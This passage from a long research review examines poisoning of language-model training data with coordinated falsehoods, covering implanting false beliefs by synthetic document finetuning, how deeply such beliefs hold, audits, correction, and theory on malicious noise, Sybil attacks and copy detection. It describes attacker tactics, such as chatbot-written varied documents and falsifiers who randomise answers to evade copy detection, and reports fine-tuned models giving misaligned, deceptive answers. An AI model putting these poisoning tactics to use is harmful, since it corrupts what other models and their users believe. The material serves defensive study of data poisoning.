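A coordinated campaign resembles the false rule more than the random errors, because its documents agree with each other. Suppose 40 of 100 documents on a question give the true answer. If the other 60 are independent mistakes spread evenly over 12 answers, each wrong answer appears in five documents and the true answer leads by 40 to 5. If one campaign wrote all 60 and they give the same false answer, that answer leads by 60 to 40. Krestnikov measured an extra preference for truth of 9 points at equal frequencies, which is small by comparison, and it disappeared when the errors agreed.

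A weakness of the comparison is that in most of Krestnikov's corpora, a false rule never conflicted with anything outside its own type of problem, whereas real claims are connected. If planted articles name the wrong city as a country's capital, documents about its parliament, embassies and airports still point to the right one. Ravfogel and colleagues' truth co-occurrence hypothesis also depends on links between claims. An invented complaint about a printer has few such links, so the objection matters less for falsehoods of that kind.

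Krestnikov tested the effect of a conflict by adding a check to each solution, such as putting the answer back into the original equation. The check worked out for correct solutions but left a remainder that varied from problem to problem for solutions based on the false rule. The 3.5-million-parameter model assigned a higher probability to the correct version in 70.9% of pairs, compared with 47.2% in the standard test of a false rule. The benefit depended on the quality of the check. The figure was 95.8% where the model could undo a calculation step by step, but only 34.8% where the check was itself an approximation, as with tangent lines.

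But the improvement did not carry over to problems without a check, where the same models preferred the correct solution in only 43.3% of pairs. The conflict made the full text of a false solution less likely, but it did not make the model reject the false answer when it stood alone, as it would in reply to an ordinary question. Part of the 70.9% could come from mass splitting, since the remainders can take many values and Krestnikov used only the pairwise measure here. The figure fell to 60.5% in the 86-million-parameter model, though he warns that the measure alone could produce such a decline.

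Evidence against the false rule helped even less when the conflict always took the same form. In an experiment from an earlier version of the paper, texts compared the false rule's prediction of 40 items with an actual count of 50. Even when half of the texts included such observations, the models showed no preference for the true rule in paired comparisons. The false rule's prediction was always too low by the first number, so a model could learn the discrepancy as one more rule. Adding a different excuse for each failure also left the preference at about 48%. Conspiracy theories often include a standard explanation for contrary evidence, such as that officials faked the figures, and a model could learn that explanation in the same way.

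Tests on ordinary language give weaker evidence for the same conclusion. Krestnikov altered details in 20,000 Wikipedia paragraphs, which contain related facts that could expose a substitution. When the substitutions were consistent, models of four sizes preferred the original paragraph in only 46% to 49% of pairs. But models trained on so little text have learned few facts that a false paragraph could contradict. The models that Churina and colleagues trained in *Layer of Truth* had already learned a great deal about the world and still adopted false answers, although almost all of their new training text was about the altered facts.

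European Union law offers a case with real documents, because the EU publishes corrections to errors in its laws but leaves the original wording online. Each corrected passage therefore has one fixed false version and one fixed true version. Gracia (2026), in *Officially corrected errors persist in AI training data*, found that 1,989 of the 2,082 errors he could check remained uncorrected in a legal training dataset. In the French version of one directive, for instance, the error required employers to keep certain records for at least one year instead of the correct two.

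Gracia then tested five open models, ranging from 7 billion to 235 billion parameters, on 59 questions whose answers depended on serious corrections. The models gave neither version in more than half of their answers. When they gave one, it was the erroneous version 45% of the time (uncertainty range 31% to 60%). Larger models did not do visibly better. When shown both passages side by side, the models chose the corrected one in 53% of cases. Naming the law made no difference.

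One would expect these results if models had no general ability to recognise the true version of a consistent error, but also if they were guessing. Without further information, the four larger models mostly chose whichever passage came second. Gracia included no control questions about passages that had never needed correction, and nobody knows how often each version appeared in the models' training data. He also compared a model trained on legal texts with the model it was built from, and found that the legal training had not strengthened its preference for the errors. An AI model did nearly all of the reading and judging in the study, and Gracia co-founded a company that develops the measurement tool.

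When he labelled each passage with its date and marked one as a correction, the four larger models chose the corrected version in 99% to 100% of cases, and the 7-billion-parameter model did so in 65%. The wording of the two passages had not changed, so the improvement came entirely from the labels.

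## Whether a falsehood learned from repetition is held as a belief

The labels in Gracia's test worked because the model had them in its input when it answered. A model that learned a falsehood in training often has no such labels and must rely on its parameters. One model may have learned only to complete "The capital of France is" with "Berlin", while another may also book a flight to Berlin for someone with a meeting at the French parliament. Both give the same wrong answer to a direct question, so asking it can't reveal which model would repeat the error in other tasks.

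### A world in which the claim is true

Safety researchers sometimes need a model with a known false belief, for example to check whether an audit can find it. They create one with *synthetic document finetuning*. A language model writes thousands of documents that presuppose the false claim, and the researchers train another model to predict that text. A fabricated majority would work in much the same way, so these experiments show how deeply a model could absorb a falsehood from one.

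*Believe It or Not* describes tests of this method on 24 false claims. For each claim, the team wrote several paragraphs about a world in which it was true, including background and consequences. A model expanded these paragraphs into 40,000 documents of about 500 tokens each, such as news articles and textbook passages. The team mixed the documents with 40,000 ordinary web pages and fine-tuned Llama 3.3 70B Instruct, an open chatbot from Meta, usually on one claim at a time. For comparison, they tried persuasive instructions in the prompt and direct edits to the parameters that store a fact.

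"Believe It or Not: How Deeply Do LLMs Believe Implanted Facts?" defines *belief depth* as how much a planted claim behaves like knowledge from ordinary pretraining. One false claim was that cakes bake at 450°F instead of 350°F. The researchers tested whether the model used this claim when writing code for a smart oven, drafting safety rules for a commercial bakery and estimating a bakery's maintenance budget. They challenged the claim by telling the model that it had just been fine-tuned on something false, asking it to find the errors in a text that repeated the claim, and having a second model argue against the claim for four turns. They also trained linear classifiers on the model's internal activations to see whether it represented the claim like a true statement.

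Persuasive instructions led the model to use the claims, but it often gave them up when challenged. Direct edits did poorly on nearly every test. Training on documents produced claims that the model both used and defended, but the result depended on how plausible the claim was:

| Kind of false claim | Example | Usually survived challenge | Strictest classifier could detect it |
|---|---|---|---|
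| Event after the training data ends | Indonesia withdrew its application to join BRICS in January 2025 | Yes | No |
| Earlier event that the training data contradicts | The golfer Dustin Johnson rejected a move to the LIV tour in 2022 | Yes | In 2 of 5 cases |
| Technical falsehood | Roman concrete heals itself by absorbing methane | Yes | Yes |
| Contradiction of basic knowledge | Gravity follows an inverse cube law | No | Yes |

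Training had little to change for the recent events, because the original model already treated many of the false versions as plausible. Across all the claims, the probability the model assigned to the false answer before training predicted much of the variation in how well training instilled it (an r² of about 0.6 on most tests). The model trained on inverse-cube gravity used that law in physics problems, but identified it as an error when asked to criticise a text.

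The last column of the table comes from a smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, and a classifier built to find any consistent internal difference between planted falsehoods and true statements. Such a difference need not mean that the model disbelieves the falsehoods. The classifier may have picked up traces of style, since the synthetic documents used words such as "surprising" far more often than web text does. A standard classifier, trained on unrelated facts, rated most planted claims as true and the facts they had replaced as false.

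The team gave Qwen3-32B, a model trained to reason before answering, up to 1,200 tokens to examine its answer and look for contradictions, but it reversed its initial position in at most 10% of cases. One response included the common advice of 350°F but still gave 450°F as the answer. Larger models held the claims at least as firmly as smaller ones. The effect also carried over from English documents to questions in Spanish, Russian, Arabic and Korean. In *Layer of Truth*, by contrast, much smaller models did not reliably repeat the planted falsehoods in Russian.

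*Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) objects that the model may only be playing a part, and adds that checking whether a planted belief took hold is no easier than finding out what an ordinary model believes. *Believe It or Not* tested the role-playing explanation by telling a model that had not been trained on the documents to pretend that a false claim was true. This model gave the false answer to direct questions, but mostly dropped it when told to examine its own reasoning. Models trained on the documents usually kept the claim under the same instruction, so simple pretence doesn't explain their answers. They could still be playing a role that the challenges failed to interrupt.

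### What made the documents work

The team then changed the documents to see which features mattered. They started with poor drafts that contradicted one another, referred to the claim only vaguely and still had blanks such as "[Name Here]". Making the documents consistent and stating the claim directly each helped a lot. Making them more realistic helped much less, and naming well-known people and institutions made almost no difference. Replacing technical terms with everyday language weakened the effect somewhat, but it also made the documents more generic, so the cause is unclear.

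These findings fit the difference between coherent and scattered errors. They also count against the idea that models discount dubious sources, at least for documents that all agree. Implicit meta-learning, in which models learn more from sources with a good record, could not operate here because none of the sources had a record.

With the total fixed at 40,000 documents, models trained on paraphrases of one text were as likely to repeat the false claim when asked about it directly as models trained on many different kinds of documents. But the models trained on varied documents were much more likely to apply the claim to related problems. An attacker who has a chatbot write reviews, news reports and forum threads may therefore do more damage than one who rewords a single article, and an audit made up of direct questions would miss the difference.

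Even explicit warnings had little effect. The team put a notice at the top of every document saying that it was synthetic and meant to make a model believe something false. In another version, they also listed which parts were false. Both notices reduced the influence of claims that contradicted basic knowledge, but barely reduced that of more plausible ones. When asked about these documents, the models easily recognised them as untrustworthy, yet training on them still changed the models' answers. A model's ability to judge a document it reads doesn't seem to control what it learns from training on it.

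One kind of warning did work. The team trained a model on conversations that began with an instruction to pretend that a set of false facts was true. When tested without the instruction, the model did not hold the claims. The team suggests that it learned the material as part of a role and kept it separate from its ordinary answers.

### Why these experiments are a hard case

The conditions in these experiments make it very hard for a model to resist. Half of the documents it saw were about one claim, and none of them disagreed. In the 5.9-trillion-token mix used for Olmo 3, the same 20 million tokens would make up about 0.0003% of the text. They would be scattered among honest documents on the same subject, and much of the training would come after them. The model in *Believe It or Not* had also finished its post-training before the false documents arrived, so nothing came later to weaken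 them. (Experiments on whether poison survives instruction tuning have had mixed results.)

The claims usually took hold at between 2,000 and 10,000 documents, well above the 250 that were enough for a backdoor. Success under such conditions shows that deep false beliefs are possible, but not that a campaign on the open web would produce them. The failures are more informative, because if 40,000 unopposed documents can't make a model defend inverse-cube gravity, a diluted campaign is unlikely to do so. Claims about events after the training data ends are closer to a data void, since no earlier text contradicts them, and they were the hardest to distinguish from real knowledge.

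In *Misinformation Without Triggers*, Tian and Rizoiu trained two small Qwen2.5 models on text that kept 465 true statements about each country's capital and added up to 1,000 false ones. With 500 false statements, the false capital had a 52% share, and the models preferred it in 18 of 33 cases. With 1,000, its share rose to 68%, and the models preferred it in all 33. This is roughly what one would expect if they matched frequencies and then picked the more likely answer. But false statements made up about 35% of all training tokens at the higher dose, so this was also a concentrated attack.

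### From answers to decisions

After training on 1,000 false statements per country, all eight of Tian and Rizoiu's models preferred the false capital in nearly every direct test. The researchers then built a guessing game to test whether the models would also act on the falsehood. A board holds eight city cards: the true capital of a country, the false one, and six capitals of other countries. The goal is to identify the right card by applying a fixed rule to the model's answers to seven yes-or-no questions, such as whether the capital of France is one of four named cities. The model never sees the board, and its training text contains nothing about the game.

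Each card has its own pattern of correct answers, and the rule picks the card whose pattern fits best. Any two patterns differ on four of the seven questions, so the rule can recover from one wrong answer. A model that consistently treated Berlin as the capital of France would lead the rule to the Berlin card every time. For comparison, the researchers trained a second copy of each model with true statements in place of the false ones. The table shows four of the eight models, with the result after truthful training to the left of each arrow and the result after false training to the right:

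| Model | Preferred the false capital in direct tests | Led to the false card | Led to the right card |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 100% | 6.9% → 21.3% | 56.5% → 34.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 99.4% | 1.1% → 2.8% | 95.8% → 88.4% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 98.6% | 3.1% → 13.4% | 88.1% → 61.7% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 99.6% | 0.3% → 2.7% | 99.4% → 96.1% |

Across all eight models, choices of the false card rose by only 1.7 to 14.4 percentage points. In the smallest model, the false claim lost most of its influence when the form of the question changed, before the rule combined any answers. This model chose the false capital 94.5% of the time from a list of eight cities. But on a single yes-or-no question that separated the two capitals, its answer favored the false one only 42.4% of the time, compared with 27% to 29% after truthful training.

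This seems to conflict with *Believe It or Not*, where planted claims spread widely into other tasks. Differences in the training text may explain the conflict. Tian and Rizoiu used short statements built from five sentence templates, which is closer to paraphrasing one text than to writing varied documents about a world where the claim is true. Their models were also smaller. Nobody has yet tried the guessing game on a model trained on varied documents.

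The models also made mistakes that looked unrelated to the planted claim. Gemma's accuracy fell by 26.4 points, but it chose the false card only 10.3 points more often, so an auditor who counted only those choices would miss most of the drop. If some answers fit Paris and others fit Berlin, the false answer, the best overall match may be a third city.

The models also sometimes switched to the false card for facts on which they had passed the direct test. At 500 false statements, each small Qwen2.5 model still preferred the true capital in 15 cases. Those cases accounted for 26 of the 63 boards on which the 0.5-billion-parameter model switched from the right card to the false one, and for 12 of 18 in the 1.5-billion-parameter model. Two truthfully trained copies differed in this way on only 3 and 1.5 boards on average. The direct test records only which capital scores higher, not by how much.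 In the smaller model's passing cases, the true capital's average lead had shrunk from 18.4 nats per token to 0.15, so the false one had become nearly as likely.

A falsehood can also enter an answer when the model writes out its steps. Tian and Rizoiu asked poisoned models for the currency or continent of a country's capital. One model correctly gave the Chilean peso when asked only for the currency used in Chile's capital, but when asked to name the capital first, it wrote "Berlin" and then gave the euro. Over 231 such questions, the three poisoned models of this size gave an answer that fitted the false city 63 times when they named the capital first, compared with once when they didn't. The researchers regard only four of these questions as a clean test, because the others failed checks on what the models already knew, so the result shows that this can happen but not how often.

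### Keeping the story and losing the number

A false news story usually contains several claims, and a model may retain only some of them. In the bushfire experiment described earlier, models trained on false posts generated 15 answers asserting arson arrests, 13 of them in response to prompts that did not mention arson. Only seven of the 15 included the posts' figure of 183 arrests. Others gave 13, 18 or 133, so a search for "183" would have missed more than half of the false accounts.

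Tian and Rizoiu then wrote passages that varied the number and the legal wording separately, and collected 12 answers for each version:

| What the passages said | Answers asserting arson arrests | Answers giving 183 |
|---|---|---|
| 24 people charged over alleged deliberately lit fires | 0 | 0 |
| 24 people arrested for arson | 7 | 0 |
| 183 people charged over alleged deliberately lit fires | 0 | 5 |
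| 183 people arrested for arson | 8 | 5 |

Models trained on text with the word "arrests" learned the false story whether or not the number was right. The experiment covered only one story, with three training runs for each version, but the wording had the same effect in all three.

In the original experiment, models gave the exact false number less often as training went on, but it still affected their decisions. The researchers asked how many people police had charged over deliberately lit fires and checked whether the answer exceeded 50 or 100. The true figure, 24, exceeds neither. Between an early and a late checkpoint, replies giving the false number, 183, fell from 22 to 3 out of 48. Fifteen of the 22 changed to 133, which is still above both thresholds. Across all replies, wrong results on the two thresholds rose from 78 to 86 out of 96. The posts don't explain all of this, since wrong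 results also rose from 55 to 68 in models trained on neutral text. Models trained on corrected posts had 48 wrong results at the late checkpoint.

### What correction repairs

Further training without the false statements did not make the models forget them. In one study, after 2,048 more updates on text that avoided the affected countries, the number of answers beginning with the false capital rose from 121 to 146 out of 165. Training on the true statements worked much better on direct tests, but its effect on the game depended on how the models had been poisoned.

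When the original false statements had replaced all the true ones, the corrected models preferred the true capital in 96.4% to 100% of direct tests. Yet they led the rule to the right card on only 10.8% of boards, below the 12.5% expected by chance. Models with the same correction but no earlier poisoning did so on 88.4% of boards.

Tian and Rizoiu conclude that correction restores the answer but not the decision, but their results don't show that the false belief survived. The poisoned models scored between 81% and 94% on the game before correction. Afterwards, only 25 of 825 boards led to the false capital, and the models answered "true" about half the time whether or not that was right. They seem to have lost the ability to answer this kind of question, though the experiment doesn't show why.

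When the poisoned text kept the true statements alongside the false ones, as the web would, correction did far less harm. The models preferred the true capital in 98.8% of direct tests and found the right card on 82.7% of boards, down from 88.8%. But the true capital's lead in the direct tests was only about a third as large as in corrected models that had never seen the false statements. Both studies used one small model and three runs, so neither gives a general estimate of how well correction works.

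### Repeating a claim without believing it

Even a shallow falsehood can have side effects. In *Knowingly Wrong*, Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3.6-27B on wrong answers to questions about mathematics, trivia, cooking and sports. They then asked it open questions on unrelated subjects and had automated graders count *misaligned* answers, those showing harmful or deceptive tendencies. For models trained on wrong mathematics answers, the misaligned share rose from 4% to over 60% as the training answers became more obviously wrong. The models gave wrong answers when writing freely but still favoured the right ones in multiple-choice tests.

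The researchers also planted false outcomes for 12 real events, each in two ways. In one version, they told the model writing the training answers to assert the false outcome and never admit it was false. In the other, they gave it a coherent story in which the outcome was true. They removed these instructions before training. The story led to deeper belief, according to a classifier of internal activations, and to fewer misaligned answers for 11 of the 12 events. Misaligned answers were more common when the trained model still represented the true outcome as more likely than the one it asserted.

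The two sets of training answers also differed in wording, so conflict between stated and internal belief may not be the only cause. If that conflict is the only cause, a clumsy campaign could leave visible signs in a model's behaviour, while the model would believe a consistent campaign's claims more deeply and show fewer signs. Screening would be unlikely to catch either kind of campaign. Llama Guard, a filter for unsafe text, flagged at most 2.2% of any false dataset, because nothing in the datasets looked harmful.

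Training a model to believe a falsehood deeply may also impair its other judgments about what is real. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* examined versions of Qwen3-8B, each trained on documents about one false fact. The researchers decoded the models' internal activations into words as the models processed false statements. Words such as "false" and "incorrect" appeared for other false facts but not for the one a model had been trained on. These models also became worse at telling real things from invented ones, such as a river that doesn't exist. False facts supplied only in the prompt impaired this ability less, but the models gave them up more readily when a user objected.

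### What an audit has to test

Direct questions can make a planted claim look stronger or weaker than it is, so an audit also needs tasks in which the claim matters but the prompt doesn't mention it. For the bushfire claim, auditors can ask for a news briefing and check each statement in it, including whether police arrested people or charged them. For a false capital, they can ask questions that depend on the city and have the model write out its steps. They should also record how far the true answer leads, since a narrow lead can hide a large shift, and challenge the model's answers over several turns. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) adds a test of whether a model applies a planted belief when it judges its own conduct.

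Every test needs a comparison with a model trained on truthful text of the same kind. After training on false statements about a capital, Qwen3.5-9B scored 4.4 points lower on MMLU, a general benchmark of multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects. Training on truthful text lowered the score by almost as much, and the 0.3-point difference could be due to chance.

A general benchmark can also miss the planted claim. Tian and Rizoiu trained the same model on documents that put the spleen on the wrong side of the body. The model gave the false location in all 12 tests written to detect the claim, but correctly answered both MMLU questions about the spleen's location.

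All of these tests require the auditor to know which claim to look for. In *Believe It or Not*, though, asking a model whether it had any surprising beliefs often revealed the planted one. The researchers think this worked because the training documents had often described the claim as surprising. If the documents had presented it as ordinary news, the question would probably not have revealed it.

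## Whether any learner can tell a false majority from a true one

An auditor can search for a planted claim because someone has already established that it is false, but a learner must use only the conflicting documents to work out which answer to discount. Some corpora don't contain enough information for any method to do this, however large the model or careful its training.

### Two worlds with the same documents

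Suppose a corpus has 100 documents on a question, of which 30 say A and 70 say B. It could have come about in either of two worlds:

| | True answer | The 30 documents that say A | The 70 documents that say B |
|---|---|---|---|
| World 1 | A | Honest | Forged |
| World 2 | B | Forged | Honest |

If the texts are word for word the same in both worlds, a learner that sees only the texts will answer A with the same probability, q, in both. It will be right with probability q in world 1, where A is true, and 1 − q in world 2, where B is true, so it can't be right more than half the time in both. A learner that always answers B, for example, is always wrong in world 1. Collecting ten times as much text doesn't help if the resulting 300 and 700 documents would also be the same in both worlds.

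A learner could still have a reason to bet on one world. By Bayes' rule,

odds after reading = odds before reading × P(texts in world 1) / P(texts in world 2).

Identical texts are equally probable in both worlds, so the last ratio is 1 and reading them doesn't change the odds. Someone who thought world 2 was nine times as likely before reading, because few people would forge 70 documents, should still think so afterwards. That person would side with majorities and be right nine times in ten, as long as large forgeries are as rare as assumed. Inexpensive machine-written text makes them more common without changing how the corpus looks.

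The symmetry breaks if the corpus contains anything more probable in one world than in the other, such as an odd mistake that appears in all 70 documents. Most real forgeries leave such a trace, but a learner still has to find it and know what it means.

### How much malicious data a learner can tolerate

Kearns and Li, in *Learning in the Presence of Malicious Errors*, used an argument of this type to prove a general limit. Their learner sees examples with labels and must find the rule behind the labels, for instance which mushrooms are edible. Each example has a probability β of coming from an adversary, who knows the true rule and can supply anything. If the learner must keep its error rate below ε on edible and poisonous mushrooms alike, it can succeed only if

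β < ε / (1 + ε).

To reach a target error of 10%, less than 9.1% of the examples can therefore be malicious, and for a target of 1%, less than 0.99%. This limit applies to every algorithm, however much data and computing power it has, as long as the set of possible rules meets a very weak condition.

The proof builds two worlds that produce the same data. Suppose white mushrooms are edible and red ones poisonous under both of two possible rules. The rules disagree about two rare kinds. One makes brown mushrooms edible and grey ones poisonous, and the other does the reverse. Each rare kind makes up 10% of the genuine examples in its class. The adversary replaces one example in 11 with the rare kind that doesn't belong:

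| Examples labelled edible | If brown is edible | If grey is edible |
|---|---|---|
| White | 900 genuine | 900 genuine |
| Brown | 100 genuine | 100 forged |
| Grey | 100 forged | 100 genuine |

The examples labelled poisonous show the same balance between brown and grey. The learner can only guess, and a wrong guess gives it an error rate of 10%.

The adversary succeeds by forging examples of only the rare mushrooms. Rearranging the formula shows that an attacker who supplies a share β of all examples can make a set of questions undecidable if those questions account for at most β/(1 − β) of the honest examples. For β = 0.001%, that is about 0.001% of the honest text. Losing the answers to those questions would hardly affect a model's average accuracy, but that text could include everything written about many small companies.

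Random errors are much easier to overcome than adversarial ones. Kearns and Li cite earlier work in which efficient algorithms learn some kinds of rule even when labels are flipped at random at any fixed rate below one half. *Is nasty noise actually harder than malicious noise?* (2025) draws the same contrast, explaining that more data can reduce the effect of random flips, whereas the noise rate is essentially a lower limit on the error when an adversary corrupts the data. Krestnikov's small language models resisted scattered errors but learned a coherent false rule, much as this theory would suggest.

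The theorem describes a worst case, in which the adversary knows even the learner's internal state. No propagandist knows that much, but the attack on the rare mushrooms requires only a rough idea of which questions have little honest text, and a propagandist could get that from a few searches.

### A short list of candidates

A learner may be able to narrow down the answer even when most of the data is forged. *Learning from Untrusted Data* (Charikar, Steinhardt and Valiant, 2016) assumes that a share α of the data is honest and that the rest could be anything. If α is one half or less, the forged data can include an exact but shifted copy of the honest data, and nothing in the data shows which copy is real. The paper therefore allows the learner to return several candidates, at least one of which must be close to the truth, an approach called *list-decodable learning*.

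The list stays short because each answer on it must have enough documents supporting it. Suppose at least 30 of 100 documents are honest and all the honest ones agree. The learner can drop every answer that has fewer than 30 documents, which leaves at most three. If only 5% of the documents are sure to be honest, up to 20 answers can remain. In general, if at least a fraction α of the documents is honest, at most 1/α answers remain.

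Charikar and colleagues proved similar results for harder problems, such as estimating an average in many dimensions. Forged data can't move the estimate far if they lie close to the honest data. If they lie far away, they form a separate cluster, which becomes another candidate. Accuracy still falls as the honest share of the data, α, shrinks. Apart from logarithmic factors, the error bound is proportional to 1/√α, so it doubles when α falls to a quarter of its former value.

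A small amount of verified data can then pick out the right candidate. With *m* candidates, about log *m* verified data points should be enough. If each point rules out half of the wrong candidates, five are enough for a list of 32 and ten for a list of 1,024. However, the result can be no more accurate than the best candidate on the list. *High-Accuracy List-Decodable Mean Estimation* (2025) notes that earlier algorithms produced only rough candidates, so the error remained large even after trusted data had selected the best one.

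If a verified document in the corpus answers the disputed question, it settles the question by itself, and the other 100 documents add nothing. Verified documents are more useful for choosing between whole groups of sources. Suppose the sites that say A and the sites that say B also contradict each other on several hundred other questions. A handful of verified answers to those questions would show which group to believe, including on questions that nobody has checked. This fails against an attacker who is accurate about everything except the target, because the two groups then agree on all the other questions and verified answers to those can't distinguish them.

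### What a thousand agreeing documents are worth

People have good reasons to trust majorities in ordinary life. Dietrich and Spiekermann (2021), in *Jury Theorems*, review the mathematics behind this trust, which goes back to the 18th-century French philosopher Condorcet. If each voter is right with a probability above one half, and the voters judge independently, a majority is more reliable than any one of them and approaches certainty as the group grows. With voters who are right 60% of the time, the results are:

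| Independent voters | Chance that the majority is right |
|---|---|
| 1 | 60% |
| 11 | 75% |
| 101 | 98% |
| 1,001 | Above 99.99% |

If 1,000 of the 1,001 voters copy the remaining one, the majority is right only as often as that voter is, 60% of the time. Dietrich and Spiekermann (2012) write that real groups "notoriously" violate the independence premise, and they blame that premise for the misleading conclusion that large crowds are infallible. From premises they consider defensible, they prove that large crowds are better than small groups but still fallible. Honest people who have all read the same mistaken report will make the same mistake, and asking more people who read it won't reveal the error.

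Statisticians can put a number on the loss. Suppose *n* sources each estimate a quantity with the same error variance σ², and each pair of errors has a correlation *r*. The variance of their average is

(σ²/n) × (1 + (n − 1)r).

With *m* independent sources it would be σ²/m. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of sources,

m = n / (1 + (n − 1)r).

Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, studied this equivalence between many dependent sources and a smaller number of independent ones. Even a weak correlation has a large effect:

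| Correlation between errors | 10 documents | 100 documents | 1,000 documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 100 | 1,000 |
| 0.01 | 9.2 | 50 | 91 |
| 0.1 | 5.3 | 9.2 | 9.9 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The effective number of independent documents never exceeds 1/r, where r is the correlation between documents. At a correlation of 0.1, the first 100 documents count as about nine independent ones, and the next 900 add less than one more.

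This gives a learner a way to be right in both of the worlds above, if it knows which documents belong together. Suppose the errors of honest documents have a correlation *r* of 0.1, and all the forged documents count as a single source. In world 1, the 30 honest documents are worth 7.7 independent sources against 1. In world 2, the 70 honest documents are worth 8.9 against 1. The true answer wins in both worlds, even though the counts of 30 and 70 are the same. These figures are only a rough guide, because the formula is for numerical estimates whose errors all have the same correlation, and nobody can determine *r* from a web page.

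### Cheap identities

Readers commonly judge whether sources are independent by their names, so ten articles by ten authors on ten websites look like ten sources, even if one person wrote them all. Computer scientists met the same problem in peer-to-peer networks, in which ordinary computers store files for one another. Such a network keeps copies of a file on several machines so that one malicious machine can't destroy it, but this protection fails if one machine is posing as several. Douceur, in *The Sybil Attack*, called forging multiple identities a *Sybil attack* and showed that, without a trusted authority to certify identities, it is always possible except under unrealistic conditions.

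His proofs show how an attacker can get around the obvious safeguards. If a network makes every newcomer solve a hard puzzle within a time limit, an attacker with 100 times the computing power of the weakest participant can pass as 100 newcomers. If the network tests newcomers at different times, the attacker can pass as any number of them, because the same computer can take every test. If a network admits anyone for whom ten existing members vouch, an attacker who gets ten false members in can use them to admit as many more as it likes. And if 1,000 honest members test newcomers at different times, even the weakest attacker can obtain 100 identities, each vouched for by a different set of ten honest members.

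A training corpus is an easier target than such a network because a developer can't set a puzzle for the author of an archived page. The human labour of writing used to act as a crude test of this kind, but language models have removed most of it, as Schroeder and colleagues argue about swarms. Forged websites can also vouch for one another through citations and links, so even many citations from unknown sites are weak evidence that a page is independent or reliable.

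Douceur points out that some systems rely implicitly on an authority, for example by identifying computers by their internet addresses, which a central body allocates. A change in how that body allocates addresses can undo the protection. A filter that treats every registered domain as a separate source would have a similar weakness, because its reliability would depend on how much registrars charge and what they check.

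### Finding copies through their shared mistakes

Documents can reveal a common origin even when their names don't. Berti-Equille, Das Sarma and colleagues observed in *Sailing the Information Ocean with Awareness of Currents* that the web makes it easy to spread a false report across many sources, and mentioned a premature obituary of Steve Jobs. In a companion paper from 2009, *Integrating Conflicting Data*, Dong, Berti-Equille and Srivastava developed a method for detecting copying from the mistakes that sources share. A question usually has one true answer and many possible false ones, so two independent sources will often agree on the truth but seldom make the same error.

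The method compares how probable each kind of agreement is with and without copying. Suppose a source is wrong 20% of the time, each question has ten equally likely false answers, and a copier takes 80% of its answers from the other source:

| What two sources give | Probability if independent | Probability if one copies | Effect on the odds of copying |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same true answer | 0.64 | 0.768 | 1.2 to 1 for |
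| The same false answer | 0.004 | 0.161 | 40 to 1 for |
| Different answers | 0.356 | 0.071 | 5 to 1 against |

Suppose two sources answer ten questions, and the odds that one copied the other start at 1 to 4. If they give the same true answer to eight questions and the same false answer to the other two, the odds rise to about 1,700 to 1. If they differ on those two instead, the odds fall to about 1 to 23.

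This method requires knowing which answers are false, which is what one is trying to find out. Dong and colleagues therefore use a program that estimates which sources copy, gives suspected copies less weight, and chooses the best-supported answers. It then uses those answers to estimate the copying again, and repeats the process. In their example, five sources list the employers of five researchers, and two of the sources copy from a third. A simple majority gets three of the five employers wrong. After discounting, the three related sources together count for about 1.25 votes, and the program gets four employers right. It gets all five right when it also gives more weight to sources that have proved accurate elsewhere.

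The method also worked on real data. Another team had provided 24,364 listings of computer science books from 877 online bookstores, which often disagreed about the authors. Dong and colleagues compared each method's answers for 100 of the books with the authors named on the covers:

| Method | Correct author lists |
|---|---|
| Simple majority | 71% |
| Weighting by accuracy only | 79% |
| Discounting copies only | 83% |
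| Both | 87% |
| Both, with allowance for similar spellings | 89% |

Weighting sources by accuracy helped here, but in simulations where 80% of the sources were copiers, accuracy weighting without copy detection did worse than a simple majority vote. Such a system counts repeated errors as true and then rates the sources that repeat them as accurate. A language model that learns to rely more on sources that agree with the rest of its training data, as in the experiments on implicit meta-learning, could make the same mistake.

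### How an attacker can hide the copying

Dong and colleagues also tested their method against deliberate falsifiers. They simulated 25 ordinary sources, only five of them independent, and added a group that gave the same false answer to one or more target questions. On other questions, the group's members either copied a leader or answered at random:

| Answers copied from the leader on other questions | Leader's accuracy on other questions | Target questions | Falsifiers needed |
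|---|---|---|---|
| All | 50% or 100% | 1 | 1,000 were not enough |
| 80% | 50% | 1 | About 500 |
| 50% | 50% | 1 | 6 |
| 80% | 100% | 1 | 4 |
| 80% | 100% | 5 | More than 700 |
| 50% | 50% | 50 | At most 100 |

A thousand exact copies failed to plant the falsehood, but six falsifiers succeeded when half of their other answers were random. Four were enough when the leader was accurate about everything else. The planted falsehood was the only one they shared, and their agreement on true answers was weak evidence of copying. With five planted falsehoods they shared more errors, which probably explains why the number of falsifiers needed rose so steeply.

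These results apply to a fabricated majority about a single claim. The 70 invented printer reviewers wrote one review each, so they can't be compared on any other question. Each pair's agreement favours copying by 40 to 1 if their shared claim is false, but by only 1.2 to 1 if it is true. The method would therefore need the answer before it could detect the copying, which is the same problem as in the two worlds.

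Incidental details in a full document can expose a forger, for example if several reviews misstate the printer's weight in the same way. But a forger can ask a chatbot to invent different details for each review. If two forged reviews share one false claim and differ on three incidental points, the evidence becomes 40 × (1/5)³, or about 0.3, which is roughly 3 to 1 against copying. Reviews are easy to vary because customers have different experiences. Forged reports of a single event are harder to vary because contradictions about who was there or what happened would weaken the false account.

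Paraphrase is a separate problem. The method compares entries in a table and, in its basic form, treats values as unrelated unless they match exactly. Adjusting it for similar spellings would connect "Univ. of Washington" with "University of Washington", but not two sentences that make the same accusation in different words. Software would first have to extract the claims from each document, and any errors in that step would make the comparison less reliable.

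The 40 to 1 figure also depends on honest errors being spread over ten false answers. With only two possible false answers, it falls to about 8 to 1. People who independently believe a popular misconception share the same error without copying it, and a method that ignores this will misclassify them as copiers. Dong and colleagues offer extensions that treat common false answers as weaker evidence of copying. This is fairer to honest people, but it also makes a forger somewhat harder to detect once the forged claim is popular.

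### Answers that are more popular than people expect

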